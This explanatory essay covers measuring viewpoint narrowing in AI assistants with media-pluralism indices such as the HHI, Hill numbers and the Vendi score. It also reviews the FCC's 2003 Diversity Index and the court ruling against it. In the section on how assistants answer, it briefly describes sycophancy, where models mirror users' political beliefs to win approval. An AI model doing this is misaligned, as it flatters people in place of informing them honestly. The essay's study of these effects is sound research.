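# Using media pluralism metrics to measure viewpoint narrowing in AI assistants

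## Media pluralism and the narrowing of AI answers

Media pluralism means that a society's news and commentary come from many independent sources and carry a range of views. Regulators in Europe and the United States have tried for decades to protect it, mostly by limiting how many newspapers and broadcasting stations one company may own. Researchers have built indices that show how concentrated the ownership, audiences or content of the news has become. People now also ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini about public affairs, which has raised two worries. One assistant may give the same few views however often people ask it, and different assistants may give the same views as each other. Both worries resemble old complaints about newspapers, so the existing indices are an appealing way to measure them. How well the indices apply to assistants depends on what regulators originally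 wanted from them.

### Why regulators counted owners

*Who Owns the Answer* (Dragomir, 2026), a study of how to extend pluralism monitoring to AI systems, traces media pluralism research to the belief that whoever shapes public opinion holds political power, and that self-government suffers when few people hold it. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses radio and television stations in the United States, reasoned similarly in 1964 that the more media owners an area has, the smaller the chance that one person or group gains "an inordinate effect" on public opinion there. The FCC repeated the argument in its *2002 Biennial Regulatory Review* (2002), the notice that opened a review of its ownership rules.

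Nobody had to show that an owner was abusing its position. The FCC wrote in the order that closed the review, *Broadcast Ownership Rules, Cross-Ownership of Broadcast Stations and Newspapers* (2003), that media outlets would have significant potential power even if their news coverage showed no slant, and that sound policy should assume owners use that power or could use it.

A government that checked newspapers and broadcasts for missing views and demanded more of them would be deciding which opinions the public needs. American courts make this hard because a rule about the content of speech generally has to be the least restrictive means of serving a compelling state interest, whereas a limit on broadcast ownership only has to be a reasonable means of serving the public interest. The FCC also saw a practical benefit in limiting ownership, which let it avoid "making inescapably subjective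 judgments about editorial decisions, viewpoints and content".

Such rules may not be neutral. In *Architectural Censorship and the FCC* (2005), published by the Cato Institute, the law professor Christopher Yoo argued that structural rules also shape content, but less visibly. One of his examples is US policy's long-standing preference for free television over pay television. Advertisers pay for the size of an audience, so a small group of viewers who care intensely about a programme cannot keep it on the air. The range of programmes therefore shrinks even though no official has objected to any of them.

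The FCC's caution about content also led it to measure viewpoint diversity indirectly. It acknowledged that it had treated the spread of sources and outlets as "proxies for viewpoint diversity" rather than as goals in themselves. Forelle (2015) points out in *The FCC and the Problem of Diversity* that the commission listed the kinds of diversity it cared about without specifying how to identify or measure them. It could therefore count owners but had no agreed way to count viewpoints.

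### From owners to what people read

Napoli (1999), in *Deconstructing the diversity principle*, split the idea of diversity into three components that researchers could measure separately. *Source diversity* is how many independent outlets or owners supply content, and how evenly. *Content diversity* is how varied the topics and viewpoints in that content are. *Exposure diversity* is how varied the content is that people actually receive. (The FCC's vocabulary differs a little: its "source diversity" refers to the producers of programmes, and its term for a spread of owners is "outlet diversity".)

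Ownership policy assumed that many independent owners would yield many viewpoints, because owners choose what their outlets carry and independent owners would choose differently. It also assumed that people with many viewpoints within reach would come across many of them. Ho and Quinn, in *Viewpoint Diversity and Media Consolidation*, describe the first assumption as one of the central premises of ownership law. The FCC kept this assumption in 2003 while conceding that the evidence for it was "not conclusive". The second assumption had received even less scrutiny. Napoli (1997), in *Rethinking Program Diversity Assessment*, observed that conventional assessments largely left out whether audiences expose themselves to the diversity on offer.

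Diversity at one point in this chain does not guarantee diversity at the next. The FCC gives the example of many stations that all build their news from the same information source, so a listener hears one account whoever owns the station. A reader in a city with twenty newspapers may only ever buy one. The book chapter *Exposure diversity as a new cultural policy objective in the digital age* calls the causal link between what is on offer and what people consume "broken", and proposes exposure as a policy target of its own. Napoli (2011), in *Diminished, Enduring, and Emergent Diversity Policy Concerns in an Evolving Media Environment*, had already found policymakers losing interest in ownership and paying more attention to media users.

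European law also distinguishes two kinds of pluralism, which counting owners cannot capture. *External pluralism* is variety across separate outlets, each of which may be one-sided; a town with four partisan newspapers has it. *Internal pluralism* is variety within a single outlet, such as a broadcaster that gives time to all four parties. In *Safeguarding media pluralism in the online environment*, a background study for the Council of Europe, Brogi and Albanesi (2026) recount that Europe began with internal pluralism, inside public broadcasting, and took up external pluralism once states had opened the market to private companies. The European Court of Human Rights accepts both as legitimate aims for rules that interfere with freedom of expression. A regulator can roughly check external pluralism from a company register, but to check internal pluralism somebody has to look at the programmes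 and judge them, a task the FCC preferred to avoid.

### How an assistant produces an answer

An assistant runs on a model, the system that produces the text. Developers first train the model on a very large body of writing, from which it learns how likely each possible next word is, given the words so far. The Council of Europe's *Guidance Note on the Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that English is overrepresented in this material and that other languages and cultures are less represented. The mix of views in the material also matters, because the model learns its patterns from it.

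Before post-training, a model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In post-training, people, or reward models that stand in for them, rate the model's answers, and developers adjust it to make highly rated answers more likely. Developers also add rules and filters about what it should decline. Post-training is one stage at which views could narrow, because answers that most raters like can displace answers that a minority would prefer. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 human judgments on each of many answers to open-ended requests. They found that reward models matched human judgments less well when the raters disagreed with one another. This finding is consistent with post-training narrowing views, but does not prove that it does.

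To answer a question, a language model computes a probability for every possible next word (strictly, every token, which may be part of a word), picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Suppose that after "The city should" the candidates are "cap" at 60%, "subsidise" at 32% and "wait" at 8%. A common setting, top-p, keeps only the most likely candidates, adding them in order until their combined probability reaches a threshold. At a threshold of 0.9, "wait" drops out and the other two rise to about 65% and 35%. Another setting, temperature, makes the probabilities more or less even. Raising it from 1 to 2, with no cut-off, would change the original figures to roughly 48%, 35% and 17%. Because of this random choice, the same question can produce different text each time, but answers with very different wording can still make the same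 recommendation.

Many assistants can also search the web before they answer and give the model the pages they find, which is usually called retrieval-augmented generation. Some keep a memory of earlier conversations. The Council of Europe singles out a further risk from post-training, sycophancy, the tendency of models to mirror a user's beliefs, including political ones, because agreement earns approval. Memory can make this effect stronger because it gives the model more of the user's beliefs to mirror.

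### Two ways for answers to narrow

In an invented example, a city is debating rent control, and four positions dominate: cap all rents, cap only the increases during a tenancy, subsidise poorer tenants instead, or leave the market alone. A researcher asks one model the question a hundred times. If 95 of the answers recommend capping increases during a tenancy, the model shows *within-model narrowing*, meaning that it returns few distinct viewpoints over repeated answers. This holds even if no two of the 95 share a sentence, because a viewpoint is a distinct position, however it is worded. If the researcher then asks three other models and they also recommend capping increases, the result is *between-model convergence*.

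Narrowness within models and convergence between them can vary independently. If each of the four models only ever presents one position, and each presents a different one, every model is as narrow as it can be, yet together they cover the whole debate, like the town's four partisan newspapers. If each model instead spreads its answers evenly over all four positions, no model is narrow, although the four are indistinguishable, and someone who asks any of them often enough will meet every view. Between-model convergence does most harm when the models are also narrow, because switching assistants then doesn't expose the user to other views.

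Internal pluralism in an assistant can mean variety within one answer or variety across many, a complication that hardly arises with newspapers. Most people ask a question once, so only variety within an answer reaches them. If a model spreads its recommendations evenly over a hundred answers but each answer contains only one, each person still sees a single recommendation.

Jiang and colleagues study the same pair of problems under the names intra-model repetition and inter-model homogeneity. In their best-known example, they asked each of 25 models 50 times for a metaphor about time, and reported that the responses fell into two groups, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". The finding applies to rent control only by analogy, because the example concerns metaphors rather than policy positions, and creative writing was the largest category in the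 collection of requests from which they drew their tests.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) seriously challenge the work of Jiang and colleagues. They agree that the river metaphor dominates, but they found many less common metaphors where the earlier description had only a second group. They also object to how similarity was measured. Jiang and colleagues used embedding similarity, which compares numerical representations of texts' meaning, and their baseline was randomly paired answers from the whole pool. Two answers to the same request will look alike partly because they share a subject. When Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% of the pairs still passed the 0.8 threshold that was supposed to signal convergence. Some excess similarity remained under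 their stricter comparison, and they leave open whether the broader effect is real.

*On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a system can answer correctly and still restrict what people learn if it keeps offering one explanation when several are valid. In its tests, leading models often returned a small, standard subset of the valid answers. An accuracy score would be even less help in detecting this narrowing on rent control, where the positions rest partly on values.

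### Where the comparison holds

Dragomir describes the older instruments as built around owner, outlet, audience and editorial line. Each of these has a rough counterpart in AI assistants, as does the article.

| News media | AI assistants | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Developer | One company may run the assistant, another may own the model and a third the computers |
| Outlet | Assistant | One model can serve several assistants |
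| Article | Answer | The assistant writes a new text each time and often names no source |
| Audience | Users | Users word their questions differently, and the assistant may adapt to them |
| Editorial line | Post-training, filters and default settings | Staff set general tendencies and approve no individual answer |

Assistants are hard to count as outlets. Five assistants that run on one model look like five outlets but behave more like stations that share a single news source. Treating answers as articles is a bigger problem. A newspaper article stays as printed, and a researcher can pull a year of them from an archive. Assistants have no such public archive, so the researcher has to ask the same question many times and treat the answers as a sample of what the assistant might have written. If an answer names no sources, the researcher may be unable to compute any source's share, even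 though journalism from a hundred outlets may have gone into it.

When an assistant adapts its answers to each user, it is harder to speak of a shared audience. A Council of Europe guidance note warns of an "audience of one", in which each person receives information made for that person alone. The note also discusses the standardisation of expression, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *CDMSI adopts Guidance Note on generative AI implications for freedom of expression*. The first concern is that answers differ between people and the second is that expression becomes more alike, but both can be true. A landlord and a tenant might each hear only their own side of an argument about rent, and their pooled answers would look varied even though each had received a narrow view. A researcher testing from a new account with no history might not detect either the variety or the narrowing.

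Assistants are easier to study than newspapers in one respect, because a researcher can ask a model the same question a thousand times in an afternoon, while nobody could ask an editor to write the same leader column that often. Researchers can therefore measure viewpoints more directly than regulators, who relied on proxies. Someone still has to decide which positions count as distinct, and that judgment is no less subjective than it was for the FCC.

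Regulators mostly measured shares of ownership and of people's attention, and they often summarised ownership shares with the Herfindahl–Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squared shares. The obvious counterparts for AI assistants are each outlet's share of the citations in AI answers and each assistant's share of use. A borrowed metric is useful here only if it measures something that exists for assistants and that changes when the range of viewpoints changes. Share of use may not meet the second condition, because ten assistants from ten developers could all recommend the same rent policy, while a single assistant with the whole market could set out four different ones.

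## How a concentration index works

Suppose a researcher puts one question about rent control to a model 100 times and sorts the answers by viewpoint. Seventy answers recommend capping increases during a tenancy, 20 recommend subsidies for poorer tenants and 10 recommend capping all rents. The HHI turns this split into one score. If the viewpoints have percentage shares s₁, s₂ and so on up to sₙ, then

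HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

which here comes to 4,900 + 400 + 100 = 5,400. The highest possible score is 10,000, when every answer takes the same position. The lowest depends on the number of positions, because n equally common ones score 10,000 ÷ n. Economists do this sum with firms' market shares, and the FCC did something similar with media outlets in 2003.

Dividing the score by 10,000 gives the probability that two answers drawn at random from the 100, with the first put back before the second is drawn, recommend the same thing. Here that probability is 54%. Squaring also makes the most common viewpoint dominate the total. The 70 answers in favour of capping increases contribute 4,900 of the 5,400 points.

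A score of 5,400 is hard to picture, so researchers often convert it to an *effective number*, which is one divided by the sum of the squared shares, with the shares written as fractions:

effective number = 1 ÷ (0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1²) = 1 ÷ 0.54 = 1.85

The answers are as concentrated as if they were split evenly among 1.85 viewpoints. They contain three viewpoints, but one is so common that the answers are less varied than an even split between two.

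Converting an index to an effective number matters most when researchers compare scores. Much of this mathematics comes from ecology. *Entropy and diversity* (Jost, 2006) argues that a community of sixteen equally common species is twice as diverse as a community of eight, and that a measure of diversity should therefore be twice as high. Many popular indices don't behave this way, including 1 minus the sum of squared shares. If a model goes from ten equally common viewpoints to five, that index drops from 0.90 to 0.80, which looks like a small loss even though the effective number drops from 10 to 5.

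Neither the HHI nor the effective number shows which viewpoints are present. None of the 100 answers recommended leaving the market alone, and including that position with a share of zero leaves the HHI at 5,400. To detect a missing view, a researcher needs a list of the views that ought to be present, which a coverage score uses.

### How much a rare view counts

The effective number above belongs to a family called *Hill numbers*. If p₁ to pₙ are the shares as fractions, the Hill number of order q is

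D(q) = (p₁^q + p₂^q + … + pₙ^q)^(1/(1−q))

The researcher chooses the order, q, which sets how much rare viewpoints count. At q = 0, every viewpoint that appears counts equally, so the result is the number of viewpoints. At q = 2, the result is the inverse of the HHI. The formula is undefined at q = 1, but as q approaches 1, the result approaches the exponential of Shannon entropy, which measures how uncertain the next answer is. Shannon entropy is −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + pₙ ln pₙ). In the rent example it is 0.80, so the result approaches e^0.80, or 2.23. At infinite q, only the most common viewpoint counts.

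| Order | What it amounts to | Model with a 70/20/10 split | Model with a 50/50 split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Plain count | 3 | 2 |
| 1 | Exponential of Shannon entropy | 2.23 | 2 |
| 2 | Inverse HHI | 1.85 | 2 |
| Infinite | One over the largest share | 1.43 | 2 |

Which of these two models is narrower depends on the order. The second model is narrower at orders 0 and 1, and the first is narrower at orders 2 and above. Such reversals are common in real data. In *Measuring diversity*, Leinster and Cobbold (2012) compared counts of sea-floor animals from 16 sites off Norway and found that the choice of order changed which site was more diverse in at least 53 of the 120 pairs. They recommend plotting the result for every order instead of reporting one number.

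Jost regards order 1 as the neutral choice because it weights each species exactly by its frequency. Lower orders favour rare species and higher ones favour common species. The HHI is of order 2, so it is a poor measure for anyone worried about minority positions. If a model gives one view in 96 of 100 answers and four other views once each, its HHI is 9,220. If those last four answers all shared a single view, the HHI would rise only to 9,232, while the plain count of views would fall from five to two.

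Low orders have a drawback, though. A view that a model gives 1% of the time has about a 37% chance of not appearing in 100 answers, so the plain count depends heavily on how many answers the researcher collects. Missing a view that rare hardly changes the HHI.

### Variety within models and between them

A researcher who pools the answers of several models and computes one HHI cannot tell whether each model's range of viewpoints has narrowed or the models have become more alike. Ecologists face the same problem when they compare neighbouring sites, so they split diversity into three quantities. *Alpha* is the diversity of a typical single site, *gamma* is the diversity of all the sites pooled, and *beta* is gamma divided by alpha. With equally weighted sites, beta ranges from 1, when the sites are identical, to the number of sites, when they share no species. For assistants, models replace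 sites and viewpoints replace species.

Two invented cases show the difference. In case 1, model X always says A and model Y always says B. In case 2, both models say A half the time and B half the time.

| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled HHI, equal use | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Gamma (pooled variety) | 2 | 2 |
| Alpha (variety within a model) | 1 | 2 |
| Beta (variety between models) | 2 | 1 |
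| Pooled HHI if X has 90% of use | 8,200 | 5,000 |

If the assistants are used equally, the pooled HHI is the same in both cases, although someone who uses only X never hears B in case 1 and probably soon hears it in case 2.

In the last row, X's market share rises to 90%. In case 1, 90% of all answers then say A, and the HHI of the answers rises to 90² + 10² = 8,200. In case 2, the mix of answers and its HHI stay the same, because people who switch from Y to X get the same mixture as before. Concentration in the market for assistants therefore changes the mix of viewpoints people receive only to the extent that the models differ.

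To compute alpha at order 2, a researcher should average the models' HHIs and then convert the average to an effective number. Jost points out that averaging the effective numbers instead can produce an alpha larger than gamma, which would mean that a typical model was more varied than all the models combined.

Unequal use causes a further problem at order 2. If X has 90% of use and always gives view A, while Y always gives view B, beta is 1.22. If Y instead spreads its answers evenly over ten views, none of them A, beta falls to 1.12, even though the models still share no views and their shares of use have not changed. Jost advises against using order 2 for this purpose when the weights are unequal. Order 1 avoids the problem, giving a beta of 1.38 in both cases. Since assistants have very unequal numbers of users, researchers who want to weight models by use should partition at order 1,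 even if they report the HHI for other purposes.

Raw indices can also make AI models' answers look more alike than they are, an error that would look like strong evidence of convergence. Jost gives the example of butterflies in a South American rainforest, where the canopy and the undergrowth have distinct populations. If diversity is measured as 1 minus the sum of squared shares, dividing the average site's diversity by the pooled diversity gives a similarity of 95%. Converting both diversities to effective numbers first gives 59%, close to the 50% that two equal communities with no species in common would score.

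### The categories problem

Someone has to sort the answers into viewpoints before the HHI can be calculated. The index treats answers in the same category as identical and answers in different categories as wholly different, so the score depends on how the categories are defined.

In the rent example, suppose that half of the 70 answers are for capping increases at inflation and the other half are for capping them at a fixed 3%. A researcher who counts these as two viewpoints gets shares of 35, 35, 20 and 10, an HHI of 2,950 and an effective number of 3.39. Another researcher might combine all 70 with the 10 answers for capping all rents, because all 80 are for some form of rent control. The HHI is then 6,800 and the effective number 1.47. Both researchers could defend the way they grouped the same 100 answers.

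Dividing every category into two equal halves exactly doubles a Hill number of any order. Ecologists call this the doubling property, and Jost counts it as a virtue because a community with twice as many kinds of thing ought to score twice as high. But if the firm and tentative versions of each viewpoint are equally common, a researcher who counts them separately also doubles the measured variety, even though no answer has changed.

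The problem is smaller when the categories are outlets, as they are when researchers compute HHIs for the sources that assistants cite. An outlet has a name and an owner, but someone has to decide where one viewpoint ends and another begins. *Narrowing the Horizon* (Peter, Simperl and Devlin, 2026) shows how much work this takes. The researchers asked models for the best solutions to climate change and extracted 95,568 distinct keywords from the answers. A clustering algorithm first grouped 12,000 of them, the researchers corrected and labelled the groups by hand, and a second algorithm assigned each remaining keyword to the group it most resembled. This produced 48 topics. A manual check found the assignments 89% accurate, but it could not show whether 48 was the right number of topics.

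Peter and colleagues used the categories to track which topics became more or less common during post-training. They argue that even a well-measured diversity total does not show which perspectives have been lost, an objection that also applies to the HHI.

### Allowing for similarity

Leinster and Cobbold wanted a measure that would not jump whenever biologists reclassified a species. They add a table of similarities, Z, in which Zᵢⱼ is 1 if categories i and j are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. For each category they compute (Zp)ᵢ, the total share of everything like it, with each category counted in proportion to its similarity. The diversity of order q is then

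D(q) = (p₁(Zp)₁^(q−1) + … + pₙ(Zp)ₙ^(q−1))^(1/(1−q))

At order 2, this is one divided by the average similarity of two answers drawn at random. If different categories all have a similarity of 0 to each other, the formula gives the ordinary Hill numbers.

With this measure, splitting the 70 answers changes the effective number much less. If the researcher gives the inflation cap and the 3% cap a similarity of 0.9 and treats all other pairs as wholly different, the split raises the effective number from 1.85 to 1.94. It rose to 3.39 when the two caps counted as unrelated.

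Allowing for similarity can also reverse a comparison. Leinster and Cobbold took six butterfly species from one rainforest survey and gave species of the same genus a similarity of 0.5. If similarity is ignored, their published counts give an effective number of 3.68 in the canopy and 3.21 in the undergrowth at order 2. Including it changes the figures to 2.43 and 2.84, which makes the undergrowth more diverse, because most of the canopy butterflies belonged to a single genus. Including similarity would likewise stop a model that offers many variations on one idea from scoring higher than a model that offers a few unrelated ideas.

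*Assessing the Geographic Diversity of AI's Platial Representations in Image Generation* (2026) applies the formula to AI output, with places in generated images instead of species. (It describes the ordinary Hill number as always the smaller of the two, which is the wrong way round. Leaving out similarity can raise the score but never lower it.)

Someone still has to choose the similarity values in the table. Leinster and Cobbold admit that they chose the value of 0.5 arbitrarily and that no standard way of assigning similarities exists. They answer that diversity does depend on which characteristics one cares about. That is reasonable, but the categories problem remains in the choice of similarities. Two researchers who once disagreed about whether the two caps were the same viewpoint can now disagree about whether their similarity is 0.9 or 0.3.

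The *Vendi score* does not use categories. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, compare every item with every other item using a similarity function that the user supplies, which produces an n-by-n table for n answers. They divide the table by n, compute its eigenvalues (numbers that summarise how many independent directions the table contains), and take the exponential of their Shannon entropy. The score ranges from 1 if all the answers are identical to n if they are all completely dissimilar. Two answers with a similarity of 0.8 have eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.1 and a Vendi score of 1.38.

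If the similarity function returns 1 for answers with the same viewpoint and 0 for all others, the eigenvalues are the viewpoints' shares. Pasarkar and Dieng (2023) prove this in *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* and use it to define Vendi scores of every order, parallel to the Hill numbers. The 70/20/10 split would again score 2.23 at order 1. They also found that the original order-1 score could miss a rare class, giving about 3 for a collection with four classes, and that lower orders detected it.

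In practice the similarity function is usually embedding similarity, which responds to wording and subject as well as viewpoint. If 100 answers all recommend the same rent policy in different words, and every pair has an embedding similarity of 0.8, the Vendi score is 4.1, although there is only one viewpoint. With 20 such answers it is 2.8, so the score also depends on how many answers the researcher collected. Schaeffer and colleagues reported the opposite error, in which different ideas look alike.

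Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested 21 such measures on collections of 10,000 items. They varied the number of categories, how evenly the items were spread among them, and how far apart the categories were, then checked whether each measure ranked the collections correctly by diversity. The Vendi score did fairly well on real text, with an average rank correlation of 0.77, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. Mean pairwise distance, the most widely used measure, did worse than several alternatives, and they advise against using it. Results for individual measures also changed with the embedding model. A measure could pass this test and still fail to separate viewpoints, because the categories were Wikipedia topics, and sentences for and against rent control have the same topic.

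### Alpha and beta measures applied to opinions

*More Is Not More* (Yao, 2026) used both kinds of measure on opinions from seven chat models to find out what makes simulated survey respondents more varied. Yao asked each model 100 open-ended questions from real users' conversations under different conditions. The model either played no role or answered as one of 20 invented people, described in anything from a single sentence about their job to a short biography. It answered once, over several turns, or in a group discussion. Another model then split each response into separate opinions, so a single answer could contribute many.

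Yao's alpha measures were mean pairwise distance, the number of clusters of similar opinions, and the Vendi score. The last two rise with the number of opinions, so Yao cut every condition in a comparison down to the same number before computing them. A one-sentence job description produced most of the gain in variety. Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 or adding an instruction to consider diverse perspectives made almost no difference. Mean pairwise distance was the main measure, which is awkward given the advice from Su and colleagues, but the cluster counts also support the basic finding about invented people. With equal numbers of opinions, the full biographies yielded 13% to 61% more clusters than no role.

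To measure beta, Yao computed the proportion of opinion clusters in one condition that had no close match in another. This proportion averaged 79% between the several-turn and group-discussion conditions. When Yao split the output of one condition randomly in half, about 30% of the clusters in each half had no match in the other, because some opinions are rare enough to turn up in only one half by chance. After subtracting this baseline, about 50% remained. A study of convergence between models would need the same check, because otherwise two samples from one model would appear to disagree.

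The second beta measure was the Vendi score of two sets of opinions combined, minus the weighted average of their separate scores. Subtraction gives different results from Jost's division. If two models each hold one view, with no overlap, subtraction gives a beta of 1. If each holds 50 equally common views, again with no overlap, it gives 50. Division gives 2 in both cases, which is easier to interpret when the question is only how far the models differ.

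Yao compared ways of prompting a model and did not compare the seven models' opinions with one another, so the results do not show how far the models converge. Applying the same measures across models instead of across prompting methods would show this.

### What the antitrust thresholds were set for

The US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission use HHI thresholds to assess mergers. Under their December 2023 guidelines, a market with an HHI above 1,800 counts as highly concentrated, and the agencies presume that a merger in such a market is harmful if it adds more than 100 points. A merger between firms with 10% and 6% of the market adds 120, for example, because 16² is 120 more than 10² + 6². The 2010 guidelines set the threshold for high concentration at 2,500, and Quillian and Nabili (2025) note in *Considering Judicial Treatment of the 2023 Merger Guidelines* that the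 2023 guidelines restored the level in force before 2010. The agencies have kept the 2023 guidelines under the second Trump administration, according to The Global Legal Post.

Hovenkamp (2026) explains in *Merger Law* that economists associated concentrated markets with higher prices and profit margins, and with firms that follow a leader's pricing instead of competing. US merger law now aims to protect buyers from higher prices. The concentration thresholds mark the point at which the agencies think a merger is likely enough to raise prices that they can presume it will.

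Market concentration thresholds do not suit viewpoints, because the number of reasonable positions on a question is unrelated to the number of firms that keeps a market competitive. If a model spread its answers evenly over the four main positions on rent control, its HHI would be 2,500, the lowest score possible with four positions. That is still highly concentrated by the 2023 standard. Getting below the 1,800 cutoff would take at least six equally common viewpoints. A threshold for viewpoints would have to rest on evidence about how hearing fewer of them affects people, and it would have to vary with the question.

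## The FCC's Diversity Index and its rejection in court

In June 2003 the FCC adopted an index of viewpoint diversity modelled on the HHI, and used it to decide where one company could own both newspapers and broadcasting stations. A year later a federal appeals court sent the new limits back to the FCC, largely because of flaws in the index. Probably no other viewpoint index has been tested so thoroughly. The FCC published its formula and reasons, companies and consumer groups attacked both, and three judges argued over them in detail. Most of their arguments would come up again with an index for AI assistants.

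### Why the FCC built it

From 1975 the FCC banned any company from owning a daily newspaper and a broadcasting station that served the same community, a blanket rule that required no measurement. In 1996 Congress ordered the FCC to review its ownership rules every two years and to repeal or change any that no longer served the public interest, and courts began to ask where the FCC's numbers came from. One rule let a company own two television stations in an area only if eight independent "voices" remained. In 2002 an appeals court sent that rule back to the FCC because the agency had counted only television stations as voices and had not adequately explained why. The Congressional Research Service (2003), which advises Congress, lists rulings of this kind among the reasons for the 2003 review.

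The FCC decided to end the ban and keep limits only in places where mergers across media would endanger diversity, so it needed a way to identify those places. It no longer wanted to count voices, because a count falls by one whether the lost voice is large or small. Under the HHI, a merger between owners with shares a and b raises the score by

(a + b)² − a² − b² = 2ab

so the loss grows with the size of both parties. The FCC gave this as a main reason for choosing the formula. Suppose two owners hold 30% of a market each and eight others hold 5% each. A merger of the two largest adds 1,800 points, and a merger of two of the smallest adds 50. The number of voices drops from ten to nine in both cases.

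The FCC conceded that one outlet may present several viewpoints, and that an issue can have more sides than an area has outlets. It claimed only that many independent owners would make a wide range of views available. In the news release that announced the rules, the FCC (2003) explained that, for constitutional reasons, its measure of viewpoint diversity did not consider the specific views an outlet expressed.

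### From a survey to a score

The FCC first gave each medium a weight, based on a survey by Nielsen, the audience research company, that asked 3,136 households which sources they had used for local news and current affairs in the past seven days. The FCC dropped magazines, which it considered mostly national, and rescaled the remaining answers to add up to 100%. It then used other data to divide the newspaper weight between dailies and weeklies, and the internet weight by type of connection.

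| Medium | Weight |
|---|---|
| Broadcast television | 33.8% |
| Radio | 24.9% |
| Daily newspapers | 20.2% |
| Internet by telephone line | 10.2% |
| Weekly newspapers | 8.6% |
| Internet by cable | 2.3% |

These are shares of all mentions, not of respondents. The average respondent named about three media, and each mention counted equally, whether the respondent relied on that medium every day or had used it once that week.

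The FCC gave cable television no weight in the Diversity Index. Of the people who got local news from television, 46.4% named cable or satellite channels as a source, but the FCC suspected that many of them were watching ordinary local stations that cable companies relay.

The FCC next split each medium's weight equally among the outlets in an area. In an area with five television stations, each received 33.8 ÷ 5 = 6.76%, regardless of its audience size or whether it broadcast any news. The FCC then added up the shares of each owner's outlets, squared each owner's total and summed the squares.

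The table below does this for an invented town in which every outlet has a different owner.

| Medium | Outlets | Share of each | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast television | 5 | 6.76% | 228.5 |
| Radio | 20 | 1.245% | 31.0 |
| Daily newspapers | 1 | 20.2% | 408.0 |
| Weekly newspapers | 1 | 8.6% | 74.0 |
| Internet | 2 | 10.2% and 2.3% | 109.3 |
| Total | | | 850.8 |

If one of the television stations buys the daily newspaper, the index rises by 2 × 6.76 × 20.2 = 273 points, to 1,124. In real areas with five stations, the average score was 911 and the average rise from such a merger was 223. The average rise is presumably lower than 273 because some of those areas have more than one daily.

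The FCC calculated averages like these for areas of different sizes and compared them with the 1,000-point threshold for a moderately concentrated market in the antitrust guidelines of the time. Areas with three or fewer television stations averaged more than 1,000, so the FCC prohibited companies there from combining television, radio and daily newspapers. It set no cross-media limits in areas with nine or more stations. In areas with four to eight, a company could own a daily newspaper, one television station and half the radio stations that the radio rules allowed, but not a newspaper and two television stations.

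### Equal shares for unequal outlets

The appeals court suspended the rules in September 2003 while it heard challenges to them. Consumer and civil rights groups thought the limits were too loose, while broadcasters and newspaper owners thought they were too strict. Both sides objected to the equal shares.

In *Prometheus Radio Project v. Federal Communications Commission* (2004), two of the three Third Circuit judges objected that the Diversity Index gave equal weight to every outlet of the same type. They used New York as an example. Its market had 23 television stations, so each received 4.3% of television's weight, or 1.5% of the whole index. One of those stations belonged to Dutchess Community College. The New York Times Company, which had a daily newspaper and a radio station, received only 1.4%, because every daily in the area got the same share of the newspaper weight. The judges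 wrote that they would have "to abandon both logic and reality" to accept that the college station contributed more to viewpoint diversity.

Equal shares can also understate the effect of a merger. Suppose the station that buys the newspaper in the invented town holds 40% of the attention people give to television news, instead of the 20% the index assigns it. Its share of the index is then 13.52%, and the merger adds 546 points, twice as many as under equal shares.

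Assuming equal shares also biases the total downward, because equal shares give the lowest possible HHI for a given number of owners. The FCC wrote that it had made the most conservative assumptions possible and that the index therefore understated diversity, but assuming equal shares tends to overstate diversity.

The FCC had a better case for equal shares than the Dutchess example suggests. It wanted to know how likely it was that someone could shut out a view, which depends on how many independent outlets might carry the view, not on how many people currently watch each one. A station with little news today can add more next year. To measure audiences for local news, officials would also have had to decide whether film reviews, for instance, count as news.

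Chief Judge Anthony Scirica dissented on this part of the case and found these reasons sufficient. He quoted the economist Bruce Owen, who had argued that new and unpopular ideas may matter most in the long run, so a regulator should count what is available regardless of how popular it currently is.

The majority replied that the FCC had weighted the media by people's actual behaviour, and had chosen the HHI because it takes size into account. Nielsen had also asked people where they got their news, which avoided having to define it. Scirica answered that habits are a better guide to the importance of a medium than to the importance of one outlet, because a radio station can switch from classic rock to all-news but cannot become a television station.

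That distinction is reasonable, but the FCC gave the court no evidence that stations often change so radically. The index was also hard to interpret because it mixed availability with use. Both are worth measuring, but a combined score does not show how many independent outlets could carry a view or how much of people's news comes from each owner.

### The weights and the internet

The weights were less certain than their decimal places suggest, because they depended on which of two defensible survey questions the FCC used. Nielsen had also asked people to name their single main source of news. By that measure television had 57.8%, newspapers 25.8%, radio 10.3% and the internet 6.1%. The FCC did not use these figures because the question covered local and national news together, but it acknowledged that its own choice gave television less weight and radio more. With the main-source weights,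 and the same split between dailies and weeklies, the merger in the invented town adds 419 points instead of 273, or about 50% more.

The judges were more concerned about the internet. Nearly 19% of respondents said they used it for local news, but the survey did not establish which sites they meant. Other evidence showed that 62% of internet users got local news from newspapers' websites and 39% visited television stations' sites. The Third Circuit reasoned that a newspaper's website adds no independent viewpoint if it republishes the newspaper. The FCC's examples of independent sites, Salon and the Drudge Report, concentrated on national news. The FCC had left cable out because it doubted that cable provided much independent local news. The court accepted this, but held that the FCC then needed a better explanation for counting the internet.

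Scirica thought 12.5% was reasonable and perhaps too low. He cited city government websites and, in Philadelphia, campaigners for a riverside path and a volunteer news site. The majority replied that a media outlet gathers news in one place and judges what is important or interesting, whereas a city council that posts its agenda is only distributing its own information.

Giving the internet any weight reduces the weight of the older media, which lowers the score of every merger between them. If the FCC had left the internet out and rescaled the other weights, the merger in the invented town would have added 357 points to the index.

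The FCC also counted the internet oddly. The two internet "outlets" in each area were the cable and telephone companies that sold people their connections, not the sites those people read. In *Statement of Commissioner Jonathan S. Adelstein, Dissenting*, one of the two commissioners who voted against the rules made a related point about new technology in general. He wrote that a homeowner can keep adding electrical sockets without getting electricity from any new source.

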